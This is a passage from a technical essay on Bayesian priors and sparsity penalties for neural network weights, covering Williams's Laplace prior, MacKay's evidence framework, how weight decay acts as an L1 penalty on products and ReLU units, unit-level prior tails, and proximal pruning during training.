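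Nobody knows any of these averages before training, and Williams gives no separate reason for fixing the average of $|w|$. One reason to fix the average of $w^2$ is that a unit sums many weighted signals, and when the weights are independent with mean zero, the variance of the sum depends on their mean squares. Fortuin reviews a related result about networks with one hidden layer and independent weights of finite variance. As the number of hidden units grows, the prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process, in which the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The outgoing weights affect this limit only through their variance. So in a wide network, Laplace and Gaussian priors of equal variance on the outgoing weights give nearly the same prior over functions, although their MAP estimates differ in sparsity.

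The symmetry reverses all the signs around a hidden unit together, so it does not imply that the weights are independent. Williams assumes independence separately. The symmetry also depends on the shape of the unit's response. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. Reversing the signs around a ReLU changes the function the network computes, so the argument does not cover these networks.

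Williams makes two exceptions. Biases get a flat prior. Direct connections from inputs to outputs get a Gaussian prior, because reversing the sign of such a weight changes the function and no hidden unit can compensate. He points out that the argument relies on a property that linear regression models generally lack. It therefore does not justify the lasso, even though the lasso uses the same penalty.

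The 1994 abstract states that the method "indicates" a Laplace prior. The published version, *Bayesian Regularization and Pruning Using a Laplace Prior* (Williams, 1995), uses "suggests" instead, which is closer to what the argument can support.

### Estimating the scale from the training data

Neither symmetry nor maximum entropy fixes $\lambda_1$. Williams treats it as unknown and averages over it, using a prior proportional to $1/\lambda_1$. This prior is flat in $\log\lambda_1$, so it gives the range from 1 to 10 the same probability as the range from 10 to 100. Write $W$ for the number of penalised weights and $S$ for the sum of their absolute values. Then

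$$p(\mathbf{w}) \propto \int_0^\infty \lambda_1^{W} e^{-\lambda_1 S}\,\frac{d\lambda_1}{\lambda_1} = \frac{(W-1)!}{S^{W}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log p(\mathbf{w}) = W\log S + \text{constant}$$

The penalty $\lambda_1 S$ has become $W \log S$. Its slope with respect to any one $|w_j|$ is $W/S$, which is one divided by the average absolute weight. Training with the logarithmic penalty therefore amounts to using an ordinary L1 penalty and continually resetting $\lambda_1$ to the current value of $W/S$. If the average absolute weight is 0.5, the effective $\lambda_1$ is 2, and if the average falls to 0.04, the effective $\lambda_1$ rises to 25.

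Taken to its limit, this feedback drives all the weights to zero. As they approach zero, $\log S$ goes to minus infinity, while the misfit stays finite if the noise level is known. The all-zero network therefore has the lowest possible objective, whatever the data. The posterior density is so concentrated there that its integral diverges, so it is not strictly a probability distribution. Training works only if it settles in a local minimum away from zero.

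Such a minimum may not exist. Suppose that four weights each have an unpenalised value of 3, with a misfit of $\frac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$ per weight. If the four weights are equal, the slope of the objective is zero when

$$w - 3 + \frac{W}{4w} = 0$$

With $W = 4$ there is a local minimum at $w = 2.62$, and below $w = 0.38$ the objective decreases as $w$ approaches zero. Adding four weights that have no effect on the fit raises $W$ to 8 and moves the minimum to $w = 2$, even though the added weights stay at zero. With six such weights, $W$ is 10 and the only minimum is at zero. Useless weights can thus drive useful ones to zero. Williams stops counting a weight once it settles at zero, warning that the network would otherwise be over-regularised.

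In *Hyperparameters*, MacKay makes the same criticism of integrating out the scale of a Gaussian prior. He imagines measuring four objects with noise of standard deviation 1 and getting 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. With the prior's width integrated out, the most probable true values are 2.8, −2.8, 2.4 and −2.4. He then adds four unmeasured objects, and the estimates for the measured ones collapse to 0.040, −0.040, 0.035 and −0.035, with error bars of only 0.11. The added objects carry no information, so the estimates should not have moved. The density has a high peak near zero, but in many dimensions the region around a peak can hold very little of the total probability.

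MacKay's alternative is the evidence framework, which he applied to neural networks in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992). It averages over the weights before choosing the scale. For each value of the Gaussian precision $\lambda_2$, it computes the evidence, or marginal likelihood, and then keeps the $\lambda_2$ with the highest value. For a linear model, or a network approximated by one near its best fit, the solution satisfies

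$$\lambda_2 = \frac{\gamma}{\sum_j w_j^2}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_a \frac{\kappa_a}{\kappa_a + \lambda_2}$$

where the $\kappa_a$ are the curvatures of the misfit along its principal directions. A direction that the data determine well adds nearly 1 to $\gamma$, and one that the data leave open adds nothing. Integrating out the scale gives the same formula with the total number of weights in place of $\gamma$. In MacKay's example, the unmeasured objects add nothing to $\gamma$, so the evidence framework's estimates stay at 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5.

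The two methods nearly agree for a Laplace prior. An L1 penalty has no curvature away from zero, and Williams shows that both methods set $\lambda_1$ to one divided by the average absolute weight once the zero weights have been removed. They differ only in how they estimate the noise.

Most practitioners use cross-validation instead. They train with several penalty strengths and keep the one that predicts held-out examples best. This doesn't assume that the prior is right, whereas Fortuin warns that the evidence can become meaningless when the prior is badly wrong. However, MacKay notes that the evidence needs no held-out data, isn't noisy like a cross-validation score, and has a gradient, so an optimiser can set many scales at once. A grid search over five values for each of two scales takes 25 training runs, and five-fold cross-validation raises that to 125.

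Different layers need different scales. Williams follows MacKay in dividing the weights into classes, and the penalty becomes a sum of terms $W_c \log S_c$, one per class. His simplest division puts weights feeding hidden units in one class and weights feeding output units in another. In 500 networks he trained on a robot-arm problem, the nonzero weights averaged 0.55 in the hidden-unit class and 1.31 in the output-unit class, so a single scale would have suited neither.

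### The robot-arm experiments

Williams tested the Laplace prior on a problem that MacKay had used for the Gaussian. The network receives the two joint angles of a robot arm and predicts the two coordinates of its hand. Williams and MacKay used the same 200 training examples, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to the targets. Williams trained ten networks at each size from 5 to 20 hidden units, using a single scale and treating the noise level as known.

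The training and test errors levelled off after about 13 hidden units because the penalty set the extra connections to zero. With MacKay's Gaussian prior, the training error kept falling as he added units, and by nearly 20 units it was close to that of the best unpenalised fit. MacKay chose the network size by comparing the evidence for different networks, and the evidence peaked at about 11 or 12 units.

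The two methods arrived at networks of similar size in different ways. MacKay trained networks of many sizes and compared them, whereas Williams could start with a network that was too large. Williams does not compare the two methods' test errors, so the experiment does not show that the Laplace prior gives better predictions. The methods also differ in how they set the prior's scale and whether they remove weights. Removing weights does not require a Laplace prior. Thodberg extended MacKay's framework to pruned networks in *Bayesian Backprop in Action*.

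In a second experiment, Williams started with 50 hidden units and a single output, which gave 201 parameters for 200 training examples. He varied the noise from 0.01 to 0.19, trained ten networks at each level, and this time let the method estimate the noise. The networks kept fewer hidden units as the noise rose. The starting size hardly mattered as long as it was large enough. For noise above 0.05, networks that started with 20 units ended with about as many as those that started with 50. Below that level, the networks that started with 50 kept more than 20. Williams contrasts his results with MacKay's report that the evidence approximation with a Gaussian prior breaks down when there are fewer than about three examples per parameter.

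These results come from small networks trained on one smooth, two-input function. They show that training with the logarithmic penalty can reach a sensible local minimum despite the penalty's degenerate one, at least when the training procedure removes weights from the count as they become zero.

### Priors built from domain knowledge

Experts who know nothing about individual weights may still know how many of the inputs are relevant and how much of the variation in the target they can explain. Cui, Havulinna and colleagues (2021) turn this knowledge into a prior in *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals*. Their motivating case is genetics, where a study may measure many variants in a gene that together explain 1% of the variation in a trait.

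A prior can encode how many inputs are relevant by giving each input an on-off switch. When the switch is off, all the weights leaving that input are zero. Usually, each switch is on independently with some probability $p$. With 400 inputs and $p = 0.05$, the number of relevant inputs has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.4, and the user cannot widen that range without changing the mean. Cui and colleagues let the user choose any distribution for the number $m$ of relevant inputs, then make every set of $m$ inputs equally likely. In one test, they made all values from 0 to 30 equally probable, with the probability falling by a factor of about 12 for each input beyond 30. The switches are no longer independent, so once the model is using 30 inputs, adding another truly relevant one makes it more likely to drop an irrelevant one.

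The second piece of knowledge sets the scale. If the network's output has variance $V$ across the inputs and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the proportion of variance explained is

$$\frac{V}{V + \sigma^2}$$

Drawing weights from the prior and computing this proportion for each draw gives the distribution that the prior implies. Cui and colleagues adjust the scale parameters by gradient descent until that distribution matches the expert's. Small changes in scale have large effects in a deep network. Raising the proportion from 20% to 80% requires quadrupling the output's standard deviation, but in a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, multiplying each layer's scale by 1.6 is enough.

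To test the prior where such knowledge exists, the researchers took seven public data sets, added 100 irrelevant inputs to each, and added noise until the inputs could explain at most 20% of the variation. On these data, predicting the average gives an error of about 1, and the best possible error is about 0.8. The prior with both kinds of knowledge had the lowest error on four of the seven data sets. On the bicycle-rental data, its error was 0.827, compared with 0.850 for a similar prior that had neither. Several of the other gains were within the margin of error. A Gaussian prior whose width was chosen by cross-validation did worse than the lasso on all seven, because the noise made the cross-validation scores too variable to pick a good width. On the original data sets, where the researchers had no real knowledge about irrelevant inputs, the sparsity part of the prior did not help.

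The genetic data covered 4,620 people and six genes, each paired with a blood metabolite to predict. Setting the prior's scale from the expected signal improved accuracy in every case. Without this adjustment, networks with a Gaussian prior sometimes did worse than predicting the average. For two of the genes, the lasso did about as well as the networks with the adjusted scale, which suggests that those genes' effects were close to linear.

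A vague prior can also carry a strong assumption about the signal. Cui and colleagues had no estimate of how predictable traffic to Wikipedia articles was, so they chose a prior under which the network was equally likely to explain any proportion of the variance, from 0 to 1. For forecasts 14 days ahead, this prior gave an error of 0.546, compared with 0.589 for a standard "noninformative" prior on the scales, which put nearly all its probability on networks that explain almost all the variance. The two priors did equally well on seven-day forecasts, which are easier.

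### Justifying a prior over weights that have no individual meaning

In the traditional Bayesian view, a prior should represent someone's actual beliefs, but Neal observes in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* that a prior over network parameters "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". Lee shows in *A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks* that weights can become hard to interpret with only two hidden units. With one logistic hidden unit, the weights give the position, steepness and height of a single step. When two units are fitted to measurements of the force on a motorcyclist's head in a crash, the curve has more bends than there are units. Each unit's contribution is about a hundred times larger than the data, and the two nearly cancel. Nobody would have guessed those weights in advance, and even a mild penalty would rule them out.

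Lee concludes that it may be unwise to pretend to know about the weights, and proposes a flat prior on all of them. The most probable weights are then the least-squares ones, which makes results easy to compare with non-Bayesian work. But a flat prior over an unlimited range can give a posterior with infinite total probability, because the fit stops changing once a unit's weights are large enough to make it a sharp step. Lee therefore limits every weight to between −100,000 and 100,000 and excludes hidden units that nearly duplicate one another. Within those limits, the prior puts 99.96% of its probability on a given weight being larger than 40 in size. For inputs of ordinary size, this makes the hidden units almost certain to be sharp steps under the prior, so a prior that is flat over weights can still strongly favor some functions over others. Lee also accepts that the flat prior gives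 no protection against overfitting, so the user has to choose the number of hidden units some other way.

The standard Gaussian also builds in an assumption about the weights that few of its users believe. Fortuin points out that in high dimensions it puts nearly all the probability in a thin spherical shell. With 1,000 weights of standard deviation 1, about 95% of the probability lies between 30.2 and 33.0 units from the origin.

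A belief about functions is easier to defend, because people can look at functions sampled from the prior and judge whether they are plausible. The variance-explained method relies on this kind of belief, which is a reasonable basis for the prior's scale. Williams similarly chooses the average size of his starting weights so that inputs of unit variance produce outputs of roughly unit variance. But very different priors over weights can imply similar functions, so a belief about functions may not be enough to choose between a Gaussian and a Laplace prior for the weights.

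Symmetry arguments don't depend on any beliefs, but they support less than Williams wanted. They justify treating positive and negative weights alike in a tanh network. They also justify giving the weights of two hidden units in the same layer the same prior, because exchanging the units leaves the function unchanged. Neither symmetry favours an L1 penalty over L2.

Weights from earlier networks could provide evidence about a prior's shape if the new problem resembles the old ones. However, the penalty used in training partly determines those weights, so the evidence is not neutral. In Williams's 500 robot-arm networks, the sizes of the nonzero weights were spread roughly evenly over an interval, rather than exponentially distributed as his prior would suggest.

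Researchers usually choose a prior for convenience. Fortuin finds that many treat the prior as a nuisance and default to a standard Gaussian, partly because the formal methods for deriving an objective prior are often intractable for large networks. Convenience is a fair reason to choose a penalty if the network's predictions are then checked on new data, but a poor reason to trust the probabilities in the posterior, which depend on the prior being at least roughly right.

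## How Gaussian priors on weights act like L1 penalties on units and products

A network's output depends on products of weights, such as the weight into a hidden unit times the weight out of it. A Gaussian prior on each factor is smooth everywhere, but at the MAP estimate it acts as an L1 penalty on the product. Weight decay alone can therefore remove whole hidden units, even though it does not set weights to zero individually.

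### Two factors and their product

Suppose that a model uses a number $w = uv$, and that $u$ and $v$ have independent Gaussian priors with the same precision $\lambda_2$. Only the product affects the fit, so the MAP estimate uses whichever pair with that product has the smallest penalty. Expanding $(|u|-|v|)^2 \ge 0$ gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u^2+v^2) \;\ge\; |uv| = |w|$$

with equality when $|u| = |v|$. The pair $(4, 1)$, for example, has half its sum of squares equal to 8.5, while $(2, 2)$ has the same product and a value of 4. Once the factors balance, the penalty $\frac{\lambda_2}{2}(u^2+v^2)$ equals $\lambda_2|w|$, an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda_2$.

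In the one-weight problem, the misfit becomes $\frac{1}{2}(uv-z)^2$. For positive $z$ the best factors are equal, and if $t$ is their common value, the objective is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(t^2-z)^2 + \lambda_2 t^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 + (\lambda_2 - z)\,t^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t^4$$

If $z$ is at most $\lambda_2$, the objective rises as $t$ moves away from zero, so both factors are zero. If $z$ is larger, the minimum is at $t^2 = z - \lambda_2$. This is soft thresholding again, even though the objective is smooth. With $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, a $z$ of 0.8 gives two factors of about 0.55 and a product of 0.3, and a $z$ of 0.3 gives zero, as with the L1 penalty.

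Kolb, Müller and colleagues prove in *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) that this equivalence holds for any loss function, including a neural network's. The factored objective and the L1 objective have the same lowest value and matching local minima, which is why some training methods for sparse networks split each weight into factors.

Replacing one weight with two parameters does not by itself produce zeros. If $w = u + v$, the penalty $(u^2 + v^2)/2$ is smallest when $u = v = w/2$. Its value there is $w^2/4$, so the penalty on $w$ is still quadratic.

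If the two factors have different precisions $\lambda_u$ and $\lambda_v$, the same argument gives an L1 strength of $\sqrt{\lambda_u\lambda_v}$. For example, precisions of 4 and 25 have the same effect on the product as two precisions of 10.

### Three or more factors

For a product of $D$ factors, the average of the squares is at least their geometric mean, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{D} u_i^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{D}{2}\,|w|^{2/D}$$

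again with equality when all the factors have the same size. Three factors give a penalty proportional to $|w|^{2/3}$, and four give $|w|^{1/2}$. These penalties behave like the other powers below 1. Four factors with $\lambda_2 = 0.25$, for example, give the penalty $0.5|w|^{0.5}$ from the earlier comparison of powers.

With more than two factors, the all-zero point is also a local minimum for any $\lambda_2$ above zero, however strongly the data favour a nonzero $w$. When three factors are all close to zero, their product is far smaller than their squares, so a small move away from zero raises the penalty more than it can improve the fit. With two factors, the product and the squares are of similar size, and zero is a minimum only if $\lambda_2$ is at least $|z|$.

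### Weight decay on ReLU units

Reversing the signs around a ReLU changes the function it computes, but rescaling does not. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the unit's incoming weights, $b$ its bias and $v$ its outgoing weight. For any positive $\gamma$,

$$v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b) = \frac{v}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\gamma\,\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \gamma b)$$

If biases carry no penalty, the MAP estimate uses the $\gamma$ that minimises the squared weights. The factorisation identity then applies with $|v|$ and the norm $\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert$ (the square root of the sum of squares) as the two factors. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, weight decay becomes

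$$\lambda_2 \sum_k |v_k|\,\lVert\mathbf{a}_k\rVert$$

where $k$ runs over the hidden units.

The underlying result is that in a network trained to a minimum with weight decay, each ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. Parhi and Nowak call this the neural balance theorem in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023). They trace an early version to 1998, although it became well known only after researchers rediscovered it in 2015.

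To see the effect on a small network, replace tanh with ReLU in the two-unit network, set the biases to zero, and suppose that all inputs are positive, as pixel intensities are. Let the first unit have incoming weights $(4, 0)$ and outgoing weight 0.25, and the second $(0, 0.5)$ and 2. The output is $x_1 + x_2$. With $\lambda_2 = 1$, three networks that compute this same function on positive inputs have very different penalties:

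| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units, unbalanced | (4, 0) and (0, 0.5) | 0.25 and 2 | 10.16 |
| Two units, balanced | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One unit | (0.84, 0.84) | 1.19 | 1.41 |

Merging the units lowers the penalty because the length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. Weight decay therefore favours the one-unit network, and the second unit's weights all go to zero together. If some inputs were negative, merging the units could change the fit. At $(1, -1)$, for example, the two-unit networks output 1 and the one-unit network outputs 0.

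The surviving unit has no zero weights, while each unit it replaced had one. The norm $\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert$ has a kink only where all the incoming weights are zero. If the incoming weights are $(1, 0.01)$, removing the smaller one reduces the norm by only 0.00005. Williams's statement that weight decay does not prune therefore holds for connections within an active unit but not for whole ReLU units. Statisticians call a penalty on the norms of whole groups of weights the group lasso.

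With an L1 penalty on the weights themselves, which corresponds to a Laplace prior, rescaling minimises $|v| + \lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_1$, where $\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute incoming weights. The minimum is $2\sqrt{|v|\,\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_1}$, so the prior acts like a square-root penalty on units. The L1 penalty also has a kink at zero for each incoming weight, so it can remove individual connections inside a unit that remains active.

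In deeper networks, most weights connect one hidden unit to another. Parhi and Nowak split each squared weight between the two units, which again gives a sum of products of norms, plus ordinary squared terms for the first and last layers. They conclude that weight decay favours few active connections between units in deep networks too. However, the objective is still not convex, and training may not find the best solution.

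With a single input, each ReLU adds a bend to the graph of the function, and $|v_k||a_k|$ is the size of the change in slope at that bend. Weight decay penalises the sum of these changes. Parhi and Nowak report that, if a straight line can be added without penalty, some best-fitting function has fewer bends than there are data points. Weight decay alone does not always select such a sparse solution. Other solutions may have more bends, because one bend that raises the slope by 2 has the same penalty as two bends that each raise it by 1.

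A tanh unit has no exact rescaling symmetry, but it is almost linear when its input is close to zero, so the argument holds approximately for units with small weights. This explains why weight decay can make the all-zero point a minimum in the original two-unit network.

### The full distribution of a product

The L1 penalty on a product comes from keeping only the most probable pair of factors. The prior distribution of the product counts every pair. For two independent standard Gaussians, the density is

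$$p(w) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(u^2 + \frac{w^2}{u^2}\Big)\right)\frac{du}{|u|} = \frac{K_0(|w|)}{\pi}$$

where $K_0$ is a modified Bessel function of the second kind. *On Stein's method for products of normal random variables and zero bias* (2013) gives this formula along with the general one for $n$ factors. The bracket in the exponent is the sum of squares for the pair $(u, w/u)$, and half of it is never below $|w|$. For large $|w|$, the density is close to $e^{-|w|}/\sqrt{2\pi|w|}$, so it falls roughly exponentially, as a Laplace density does. Close to zero, it grows without limit, like $-\log|w|/\pi$.

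An exact Laplace density requires two products. The sum $w = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2$ has density $\frac{1}{2}e^{-|w|}$. This is again a Gaussian with an exponentially distributed variance, because for fixed $v_1$ and $v_2$ the sum is Gaussian with variance $v_1^2 + v_2^2$, which is itself exponentially distributed. The sum of four products has density $\frac{1}{4}(1+|w|)e^{-|w|}$, which has zero slope at $w = 0$. These densities follow from the formulas for averages of such products collected in Gaunt (2021), *The basic distributional theory for the product of zero mean correlated normal*.

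| $\lvert w\rvert$ | One product | Sum of two (Laplace) | Sum of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.50 | 0.495 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.452 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0034 | 0.010 |

The MAP penalty is the same in all three columns. However many products sum to $w$, the smallest possible value of half the sum of squared weights is $|w|$, because splitting $w$ across several products can't give a smaller value than putting it all in one product of two weights with equal magnitude. A linear network with four hidden units therefore has a MAP penalty with a kink at $w = 0$, even though its prior density over $w$ has no kink.

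The location of the mode also depends on which quantities we maximise over. For example, with one product, $z = 3$, and both precisions and the noise variance equal to 1, maximising over $u$ and $v$ gives $w = 2$. If we instead use the density of $w$ itself as the prior and maximise over $w$, we get $w = 0$ for any finite amount of data, because the prior density is infinite there. Posterior averages, such as the mean of $w$, are the same either way.

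Like the Laplace prior, this density gives zero probability to $w$ being exactly zero, despite its infinite peak there. A product has about a 3.6% chance of lying within 0.01 of zero, compared with 1.0% under the Laplace density in the table.

### The prior on a hidden unit's output

A unit in the second hidden layer is a sum of products: each incoming weight multiplies the output of a unit below. Deeper units involve longer products. Vladimirova and three co-authors worked out how fast the resulting tails fall in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*. For a fixed input, the tail probability of a unit in layer $\ell$ has an upper bound that behaves like

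$$P(|U^{(\ell)}| \ge u) \lesssim \exp\!\left(-|u|^{2/\ell}/K\right)$$

where $K$ is a positive constant. The exponents 2 and 1 give the Gaussian-type and exponential-type tails mentioned earlier for the first two layers, and the third layer's exponent is 2/3.

The theorem assumes that the weights and biases are independent Gaussians with mean zero and a fixed variance. The activation function must grow at least linearly in one direction and no faster than linearly in either. ReLU satisfies this, but tanh and the logistic function do not, because their outputs are bounded. Networks that use these bounded functions keep Gaussian-type tails at every depth. The paper also shows that pooling and normalisation layers leave the exponent unchanged, so the result extends to convolutional networks.

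The proof tracks how fast the moments of a unit grow. For a Gaussian variable $X$, $(E|X|^k)^{1/k}$ grows like $\sqrt{k}$. A unit in the first layer is a weighted sum of fixed inputs, so it is Gaussian and has this growth rate, and the activation function changes the rate only by a constant factor. In the next layer, each output is multiplied by an independent Gaussian weight, which contributes another factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Adding the products together does not reduce this rate, because the proof also shows that powers of the units in a layer never have negative covariance. By induction, the rate in layer $\ell$ is $k^{\ell/2}$. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues, 2019) proves that a growth rate of $k^{\theta}$ corresponds to a tail with exponent $1/\theta$, and names the family of distributions with tails bounded in this way.

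*Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard, 2021) adds a lower bound, which is needed to show that the tails are heavy. It has the same exponent as the upper bound, up to slowly varying factors, and holds for ReLU networks of any finite width. The theorem also covers other weight priors. The reciprocal of a unit's tail exponent is the sum of the reciprocals of the weights' tail exponents in its layer and all earlier layers, so with Laplace weights the exponent is 1 in the first layer and 1/2 in the second.

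The 2019 paper illustrated its theorem with a 100-layer ReLU network whose layers narrowed from 1,000 units to 10. The experiment kept one random input with 10,000 features fixed across 100,000 sets of weights drawn from the prior, and the paper plotted the tails for layers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100. The first layer's tail looked Gaussian, and the last layer's was extremely flat.

In a network this wide, though, the second layer is hard to tell from a Gaussian. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, calculate the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, for layers of equal width $m$:

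$$3\left(\frac{m+5}{m}\right)^{\ell-1}$$

A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and a Laplace density has 6. In the 100-layer network, the second layer's kurtosis is 3.015, and the difference from 3 is about the size of the sampling error in 100,000 draws. Applying the formula layer by layer gives a kurtosis of about 23 for the last layer. The second layer does have an exponential tail, but it begins so far out that draws from the prior almost never reach it. The tail is clearer in narrow networks. The 2021 tail paper simulated four layers of four units, where the second layer's kurtosis is 6.75. Judged by eye, the measured tails roughly followed the predicted exponents.

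### From tails to penalties

The 2019 paper interprets its result as a penalty on units that changes with depth: L2 in the first layer, L1 in the second, and $|u|^{2/\ell}$ in layer $\ell$. Such a penalty would make deeper units increasingly sparse, but the theorem does not establish that they are.

Whether a penalty produces exact zeros depends on its shape at zero, not on its tails. The sum of four products has an exponential tail, but near zero its negative log density is about $w^2/2$ plus a constant, the same as for a standard Gaussian. Used as a penalty on $w$, it would shrink small values without setting any to zero. The tails affect how much an estimate shrinks large values. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coulson and Wells, 2026) uses a ReLU network's output as the prior for estimating a vector of three or more means from noisy observations. It proves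 that with fixed prior scales the tails are too light at any finite depth, so in the worst case the Bayesian estimate has a larger expected squared error than the raw observations.

The paper's penalty is a sum over units plus an unspecified term for the dependence between them. That dependence matters a great deal. If we fix the outputs of one layer, the inputs to the next layer's activation functions are independent Gaussians with a common variance, proportional to the squared norm of those outputs. When that norm is large, these inputs all tend to be large in magnitude, with random signs. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units*, prove that these inputs are uncorrelated but not independent from the second layer on.

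The units in a layer share a variance, which makes their joint density spherically symmetric. Noci and colleagues' exact formula depends only on the norm of the layer's vector of units, and Coulson and Wells write the same density as a mixture of spherical Gaussians with different widths. For two units in the second layer, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ are therefore equally probable, whereas their L1 penalties would be 1 and about 1.41. The lasso produces zeros because the contours of its penalty are diamonds with corners on the axes, but this explanation does not apply to the units of a layer.

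ReLU networks do have a nonzero probability that every unit in a layer is off at a given input, so that the next layer receives only zeros. Noci and colleagues' formula puts this probability at 1/4 for one hidden layer of two units and about 1 in 1,000 for a layer of ten. But a unit that is off at one input may be active at another, so these zeros do not make the network smaller.

Training also maximises the posterior density over weights. A density over units at one input has different peaks, as we saw for the single product, and a training set constrains the same weights at many inputs at once. We therefore need the factorisation argument, which works directly with the weights, to find out which units weight decay removes.

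The two approaches nevertheless give the same exponents, because a large product is most likely to come from factors of similar size. *Right-tail asymptotics for products of independent normal random variables* (Chvoinikov and Šiaulys, 2026) shows that these balanced combinations dominate the tail. For $n$ factors of unit variance, the leading term in the probability that the product exceeds $x$ is $\exp(-\frac{n}{2}x^{2/n})$, and $\frac{n}{2}x^{2/n}$ is exactly the penalty on $n$ balanced factors at the MAP estimate. The agreement holds only far from zero, where balanced combinations dominate. Near zero, many combinations contribute to the density, and the MAP penalty no longer describes it.

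## Reaching exact zeros when training by gradient descent

The L1 conditions determine which weights are zero at a minimum, but training still has to reach those values. Most networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples at each step and moves each weight downhill by that slope times the learning rate $\eta$. If the loss includes an L1 penalty, this brings many weights close to zero but almost none exactly to zero.

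### Why plain gradient descent misses zero

In the one-weight problem with $z = 0.3$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, the minimum is at exactly zero, but the weight never settles under gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope of the objective is $w + 0.2$ for positive $w$ and $w - 0.8$ for negative $w$. From $w = 0.05$ the slope is 0.25, so the first step moves the weight to 0.025, and the second moves it to 0.0025. The slope is still about 0.2, so the third step overshoots to −0.018. For negative $w$, the penalty and the misfit both decrease as $w$ increases, and the fourth step takes the weight to 0.064. The next values are 0.038, 0.014, −0.008 and 0.073.

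The weight stays between −0.02 and 0.08. Even if it landed on zero, it would leave again, because software usually takes the slope of $|w|$ at zero to be 0. The next step would then depend only on the slope of the misfit and would move the weight to 0.03. A learning rate of 0.01 narrows the range to between −0.002 and 0.008.

Weight decay does not overshoot in this way, because the amount it subtracts is proportional to the weight. If a weight has no effect on the fit, each step with $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ multiplies it by 0.95, so it gets closer to zero without reaching or crossing it. Schindler, Roth and colleagues (2019) compared the two updates in an 18-layer image classifier in *Parameterized Structured Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*. They gave each group of weights a shared multiplier and penalised the multipliers. Some of the trained multipliers formed peaks that appeared to be at zero,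 but their values were not exactly zero.

### Gradient step, then soft threshold

Each step of proximal training first moves the weight using the slope of the misfit alone, then applies soft thresholding with a threshold of $\eta\lambda_1$, here 0.05. From $w = 0.05$, the gradient step gives 0.075 and thresholding reduces it to 0.025. The second step gives 0.0025, as before, because the two procedures agree until a weight is about to cross zero. On the third step, the gradient moves the weight to 0.032, which is below the threshold, so the weight becomes exactly zero. Each later gradient step moves it only to 0.03, and thresholding returns it to zero. If the prior also has a Gaussian factor, the only change is that the thresholded result is divided by $1 + \eta\lambda_2$.

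Small batches weaken this guarantee. A weight leaves zero whenever the slope on one batch exceeds $\lambda_1$, even if the slope over the whole training set does not. If the best value for one batch were 0.8 instead of 0.3, the weight would jump to 0.03 and need two ordinary steps to return to zero. A lower learning rate makes these jumps smaller but not less frequent, because the gradient step and the threshold shrink together. Larger batches make them less frequent.

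Soft thresholding takes only one simple operation per weight. Even so, *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber et al., 2025) notes that researchers rarely apply proximal methods to deep networks or even include them in comparisons.

### Williams's freezing rule

Williams designed his pruning algorithm for optimisers that search along a line in weight space for the lowest point of the objective. He expected most of them to handle the kink in his penalty but to leave many weights negligibly small rather than exactly zero. His algorithm therefore tests whether each weight that crosses zero should stay at zero.

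The test compares the slope of the objective on the two sides of zero. With $z = 0.3$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, the slope is 0.2 just above zero and −0.8 just below, so the objective rises in both directions and the weight should stay at zero. With $z = 0.8$, the slopes are −0.3 and −1.3. Both are negative, so increasing the weight lowers the objective, and the weight should continue past zero to a positive value.

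An optimiser will almost never set a weight to exactly zero by itself, so the algorithm adjusts the length of its step. It finds the point nearest the proposed stopping point at which some weight equals zero. If moving there changes the step length by no more than 10%, the step keeps at least 99% of the expected improvement, assuming the objective is roughly quadratic along the line. Williams found that accepting any point up to twice the proposed distance also worked.

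A weight that passes the test stays frozen at zero for the rest of training. The algorithm then removes redundant hidden units. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are frozen, the algorithm can set its incoming weights and bias to zero too. If all its incoming weights are frozen, its output is constant, so the algorithm adds that constant's effect to the biases of the next layer and removes the outgoing weights. In the 500 robot-arm networks, which each started with 20 hidden units, 47% of the weights into hidden units and 38% of the weights into the output ended at zero.

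Freezing a weight at zero permanently can be a mistake, because the test depends on the values of all the other weights at that moment, and a weight that was useless early in training might have become useful later. The finished network may then not be a minimum of the full objective. The method is also hard to scale up. It sets at most one weight to zero per step, apart from those it removes with a dead unit, so removing 900,000 weights could take about as many steps. Williams points out that even when training uses small batches, the test needs the slope summed over the whole training set.

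### Cutting small weights after training

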